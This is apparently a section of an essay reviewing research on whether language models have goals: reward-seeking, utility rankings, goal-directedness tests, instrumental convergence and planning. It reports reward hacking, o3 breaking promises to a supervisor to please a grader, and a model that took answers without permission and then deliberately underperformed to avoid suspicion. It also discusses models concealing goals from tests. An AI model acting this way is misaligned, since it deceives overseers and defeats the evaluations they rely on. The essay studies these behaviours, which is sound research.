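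Turner's argument doesn't rule out a model that wants reward. A model that understood how its developers trained it might aim for a high score on every task, and training would reinforce that aim along with any useful habits. The worry is more serious because rewards are imperfect, so a model can earn a high score without doing what its developers intended. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe this problem, known as reward hacking, as pervasive.

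But reward hacking can also be a habit. In one of Du and colleagues' longer training runs, the average response to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model learned to give only the answer. It still earned high rewards, and still wrote full solutions to problems it hadn't seen. A model that wanted reward might do this, since it would need the working only for new problems, but so might a model that wanted nothing and had learned a shortcut for familiar ones. An experimenter could try to tell them apart by offering a reward for something that training had never reinforced, telling the model about it, and seeing whether it changed its behaviour to get the reward.

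## Do today's reasoning models have goals of their own?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model was pursuing reward. The researchers used snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different points in a reward-training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping a promise to its supervisor.

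More reward training made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader would reward. A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. If training had only given the model a habit of finishing tasks, it should have broken the promise about equally often whichever description it read.

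That may still be only a task aim, with the grader's approval serving as the model's standard for success on the task at hand. A schoolchild can similarly work out what an examiner is looking for without caring about exams once they are over. The model would show an outcome preference if it also tried to get easier tasks or to stop anyone from replacing a generous grader, but the experiment gave it no opportunity to do either.

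A model with an outcome preference should also rank states of the world similarly across tasks and choose its outputs to bring about the states it ranks highly. A good reasoner without outcome preferences would refute claim 4, that a general reasoner must have them. Finding a model that has them wouldn't prove the claim, because that model might reason just as well without them.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

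Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a stable ranking in 23 language models. They used a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then fitted a utility function to the answers. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, because a model doesn't always answer the same way, and

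chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the standard bell-curve formula for turning a gap into a probability. If the parrot averages 1, the alternative averages 0, and both have a spread of 0.7, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

The largest models had circular preferences, like the fruit trader's, in less than 1% of all sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for a model that settled each pair by tossing a coin. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

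A consistent ranking isn't necessarily a preference. A model trained on text about what people consider good and bad could rank 500 outcomes consistently, just as it could rank 500 mountains by height. The exchange rate between Japanese and American lives is harder to explain this way, since few people would endorse it.

The rankings also depend on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The broad order was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet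 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Earlier tests missed this because they mostly reworded the question, which makes much less difference. When Trhlik and colleagues ran a related test of one model's opinions about countries, paraphrasing significantly shifted 10% of comparisons, while changing the task significantly shifted 37%. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already asked whether the cultural values that surveys find in models reflect the models or the survey's design.

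*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models prefer more of a good thing. It used 100 "ladders" of seven statements in which one desirable feature gets steadily stronger. For example, a ladder might start with a drug that slightly eases a disease and end with one that cures it. A consistent model should choose the drug over some fixed alternative at least as often each time the drug improves. Versions of GPT-5.4 passed between 25% and 74% of the time. Every version scored higher when it reasoned before answering, but larger versions did not always do better than smaller ones. The test is strict, because a model fails a ladder if it chooses the improved option less often at even one step. A model with a 95% chance of avoiding such a dip at each of the six steps would pass only 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

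Models can also be inconsistent when they estimate other people's preferences. If a model estimates that a user would pay at most $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the user would pay at most $10 to swap the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers. The answers are estimates of the user's preferences, so they are evidence about how consistently models judge, not about the models' own preferences.

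A utility function fitted to a model's choices in one context is therefore a poor guide to its choices in another. This doesn't show that models have no preferences, since people's choices also change with the setting.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The rankings they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of choices held out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, technical failure reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a certain number of animals. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the entries without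 knowing which version of the prompt had produced them.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of contests it won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is no better than chance. The models were able to do better work, since a direct appeal improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that a preference in the questionnaire sense need not be an outcome preference. Doubt that the sponsor existed seems unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because the models did worse work when the cause was harmful.

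The result for harmful causes is the experiment's best evidence of a preference about outcomes. But it could instead be a trained reaction to harmful material in the prompt, because developers teach models not to help with harmful projects. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their refusals and their advice on donations.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related gap between answers and behaviour, with models giving more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered one-off questions than when they played strategic games.

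### Doing less than they can

Researchers can also give a model a goal and measure how much of its ability it uses. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study led from Google DeepMind, asked models to build towers from simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong answers. The researchers tested separately how well each model could measure a block, calculated how tall its towers should therefore be, and scored it by

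goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose random choices produce towers that average 15 cm. The model measures well enough that its towers should average 17 cm, but they average 16 cm. Its score is then 1/2.

Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

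These scores measure how well a task aim guides a model, so high scores support claim 3, that evaluation must serve a task aim, at least as a description of how models work. They provide little evidence about claim 4, since a route planner that always found the best route on its map would also score 1. A low score could even be a sign of some other goal. Everitt and colleagues mention, for example, that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. The study also left out reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions.

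In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model may have been responding to a familiar cue, as the beavers were when they built a dam on top of a loudspeaker, even though it looked as if it wanted keys.

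Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has a goal, because a model may lack the ability to reach a goal it has, and a model with a hidden goal may behave well because that serves the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activity too. Before the model reasoned, they could read from this activity a rough map of its position and the goal square. After it reasoned, the map was less clear but the next move was clearer. The model therefore represented the goal of its task, much as the taxi network's compass represented its destination.

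### Consistent mistakes and random ones

A system that reliably pursued the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by splitting models' errors into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose two systems each have to keep 100 litres of water in a tank. One always leaves 110 litres, while the other leaves 90 litres half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first system's error comes entirely from bias and the second's entirely from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

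They ran several models at least 30 times on each question or task, including science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance between runs. Even on the same question, longer answers were less consistent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy, so the pattern isn't only because hard questions take longer. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

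Long reasoning may be a symptom of error-incoherence rather than its cause. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in most of them. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced it.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour, but think it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal steadily. That is a reasonable inference from how these models fail, but random errors don't show that a system has no steady aim. A student who wants to pass an exam may still guess differently each time she sees a question she can't answer. Consistent errors don't show a wrong goal either, since someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will get that question wrong every time. Their method also needs a known right answer to measure bias, so it can't search for a goal that nobody has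 thought of.

### Talk of shutdown during training

Many researchers expect agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. If reward training gave models preferences about outcomes, it might also make them favour these means more.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of the model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of its training. Each version responded to 76 tasks about matters such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judged whether each response showed this kind of reasoning. After the model had learned from worked examples, 19 of the 76 responses did. The number rose to 29 after training on which of two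 answers was better, and to 35 early in reward training, then fell to 9 by the end of reward training.

This counts against the idea that reward training steadily makes models more power-seeking. However, a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak, which is little better than chance. The test also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, when a model trained to write long chains of thought may often have still been reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that even a response that scores as power-seeking doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

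The fall in OLMo-3 is compatible with the rise in grader-following in o3. A model rewarded for correct mathematics gets no practice in avoiding shutdown, but working out what the grader checks can help it on many tasks.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Some evidence of aims comes from a model's internal representations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) recounts that the network represented "rabbit" before writing the second line. When the researchers changed that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

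Hanna and Ameisen argue that only this kind of intervention can show planning, because a future word may be predictable from a network's activity without the network using that information. They also require the planned word to influence the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, they found internal features for "accountant", and switching these off made "an" less likely. But when they asked Qwen-3 models for rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

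Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activity of three families of models at the end of the first line. But only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information stored there. The others kept using the word they had to rhyme with.

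A planned rhyme is a very small task aim that guides the choice of words for only one line. It therefore fits claim 3, and it shows that an aim can guide a network without any written reasoning. Like the chess network's ability to look two turns ahead, it is not an outcome preference.

### Signals of progress

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked in language models for something like the noughts-and-crosses program's value function. They found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they called "value neurons", were enough to predict whether the model would get a problem right before it began its answer. Other neurons, which they named after the brain chemical dopamine, became more active when the reasoning made unexpected progress and less active when it went wrong.

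Switching off the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer cut a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%. Switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference. Switching off the value neurons had little effect on two tests of factual recall, where accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other.

If this holds up, it is evidence for claim 2, that a reasoner must evaluate its thoughts, because the model reasoned much worse without signals that track how well a solution is going. But Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because some of the neurons may simply have unusually large activity. Any damage also has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution than in a short factual answer. And despite their names, these signals only forecast success and don't make the network want it.

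None of these experiments tested claim 4 in the same way, which would mean finding an outcome preference in a network, removing it and checking whether the model could still reason.

### Whose goal is it?

The goals in the block-building and grid experiments came from the user. Even a goal that a model shows without instructions may not belong to the network as a whole, because a network trained on human writing can portray many characters. For example, it can write a play about a miser and a spendthrift without having either character's attitude to money.

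Ajayi and colleagues describe a theory that models learn many characters from text and role-play one of them in conversation. On this view, the helpful assistant is also a character. But they also cite experiments suggesting that a character is more than a performance, because it corresponds to stable patterns inside the network that affect many kinds of behaviour.

In the Utility Engineering study, Mazeika and colleagues had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer as more than 30 politicians and political groups, and calculated utilities for each. Because the same network produced dozens of rankings, a utility function that fits a model's answers well could describe the network or only the character it was playing.

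A model may take on a character even when a question specifies no character or task. Trhlik and colleagues found that models answered bare questions in a formal, essay-like style and ranked outcomes differently than in other contexts, so a bare question also acted as a context. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predicted a single model's choices better than one did, as we would expect if different characters sometimes answered. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) examines models' tendency to favour themselves, which it describes as activated by minimal cues about a model's identity. A preference that depends on such cues may belong to the character they bring out.

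This distinction may not matter much to someone dealing with the system. If developers trained a character so thoroughly that it appeared in every conversation and kept trying to bring about the same outcome, the system would in practice have an outcome preference. The distinction would matter more for claim 4, because the preference might be easy to separate from the reasoning. An experimenter could test this by having one network solve the same problems while playing several characters with opposite wishes about the world. If it did equally well each time, its reasoning would not require any particular character's wishes.

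*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that only appear to have a goal from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. In the block experiments, the goal was in the prompt. If the user replaced the instruction to build a tall tower with one to build a short tower, a model with no other aim should switch. In the o3 experiment, the invented documents changed what the model believed about the grader, but its tendency to act on such beliefs was already in the weights and had grown during training. That tendency is a better candidate for a stored goal than anything in the block experiments.

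For a goal to be stable, a model must store it and also have some way to preserve it when circumstances or people disturb it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own values had changed. But they add that this doesn't show present-day models resisting such changes, and they retrained a model so that its choices resembled those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A model that rates a change poorly when asked about it, but does nothing to prevent it, has at most a weak mechanism for keeping its goals stable.

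### Goals these tests would miss

Developers can't tell which goal a model has from its behaviour when different goals would lead to the same rewarded behaviour. For example, a model that cares about users and one that cares about its grader will give the same answers if the grader rewards helping users. Højmark and colleagues could distinguish these goals only because they created a conflict between them, and a researcher who doesn't suspect a particular goal won't know which conflict to create.

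A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model decides to side with users against the grader because it expects graders to reward that choice. They also describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A test that relies on what a model writes or submits could miss a goal that the model conceals in this way.

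Examining the network's internal activity makes concealment harder, but researchers usually have to decide in advance what to look for. A probe trained to find a rhyme or a goal square won't detect a wish to stay switched on. It may also find information the network never uses, as it did with rhymes in most of the models Ma and Rui studied.

Most of these tests also end when the model has chosen an option or finished a task. None followed a model for months to see whether it kept returning to the same result. The business test suggested earlier would allow time for a preference about outcomes to show, but a model that recognised that closing the business was a test could agree to it and wait.
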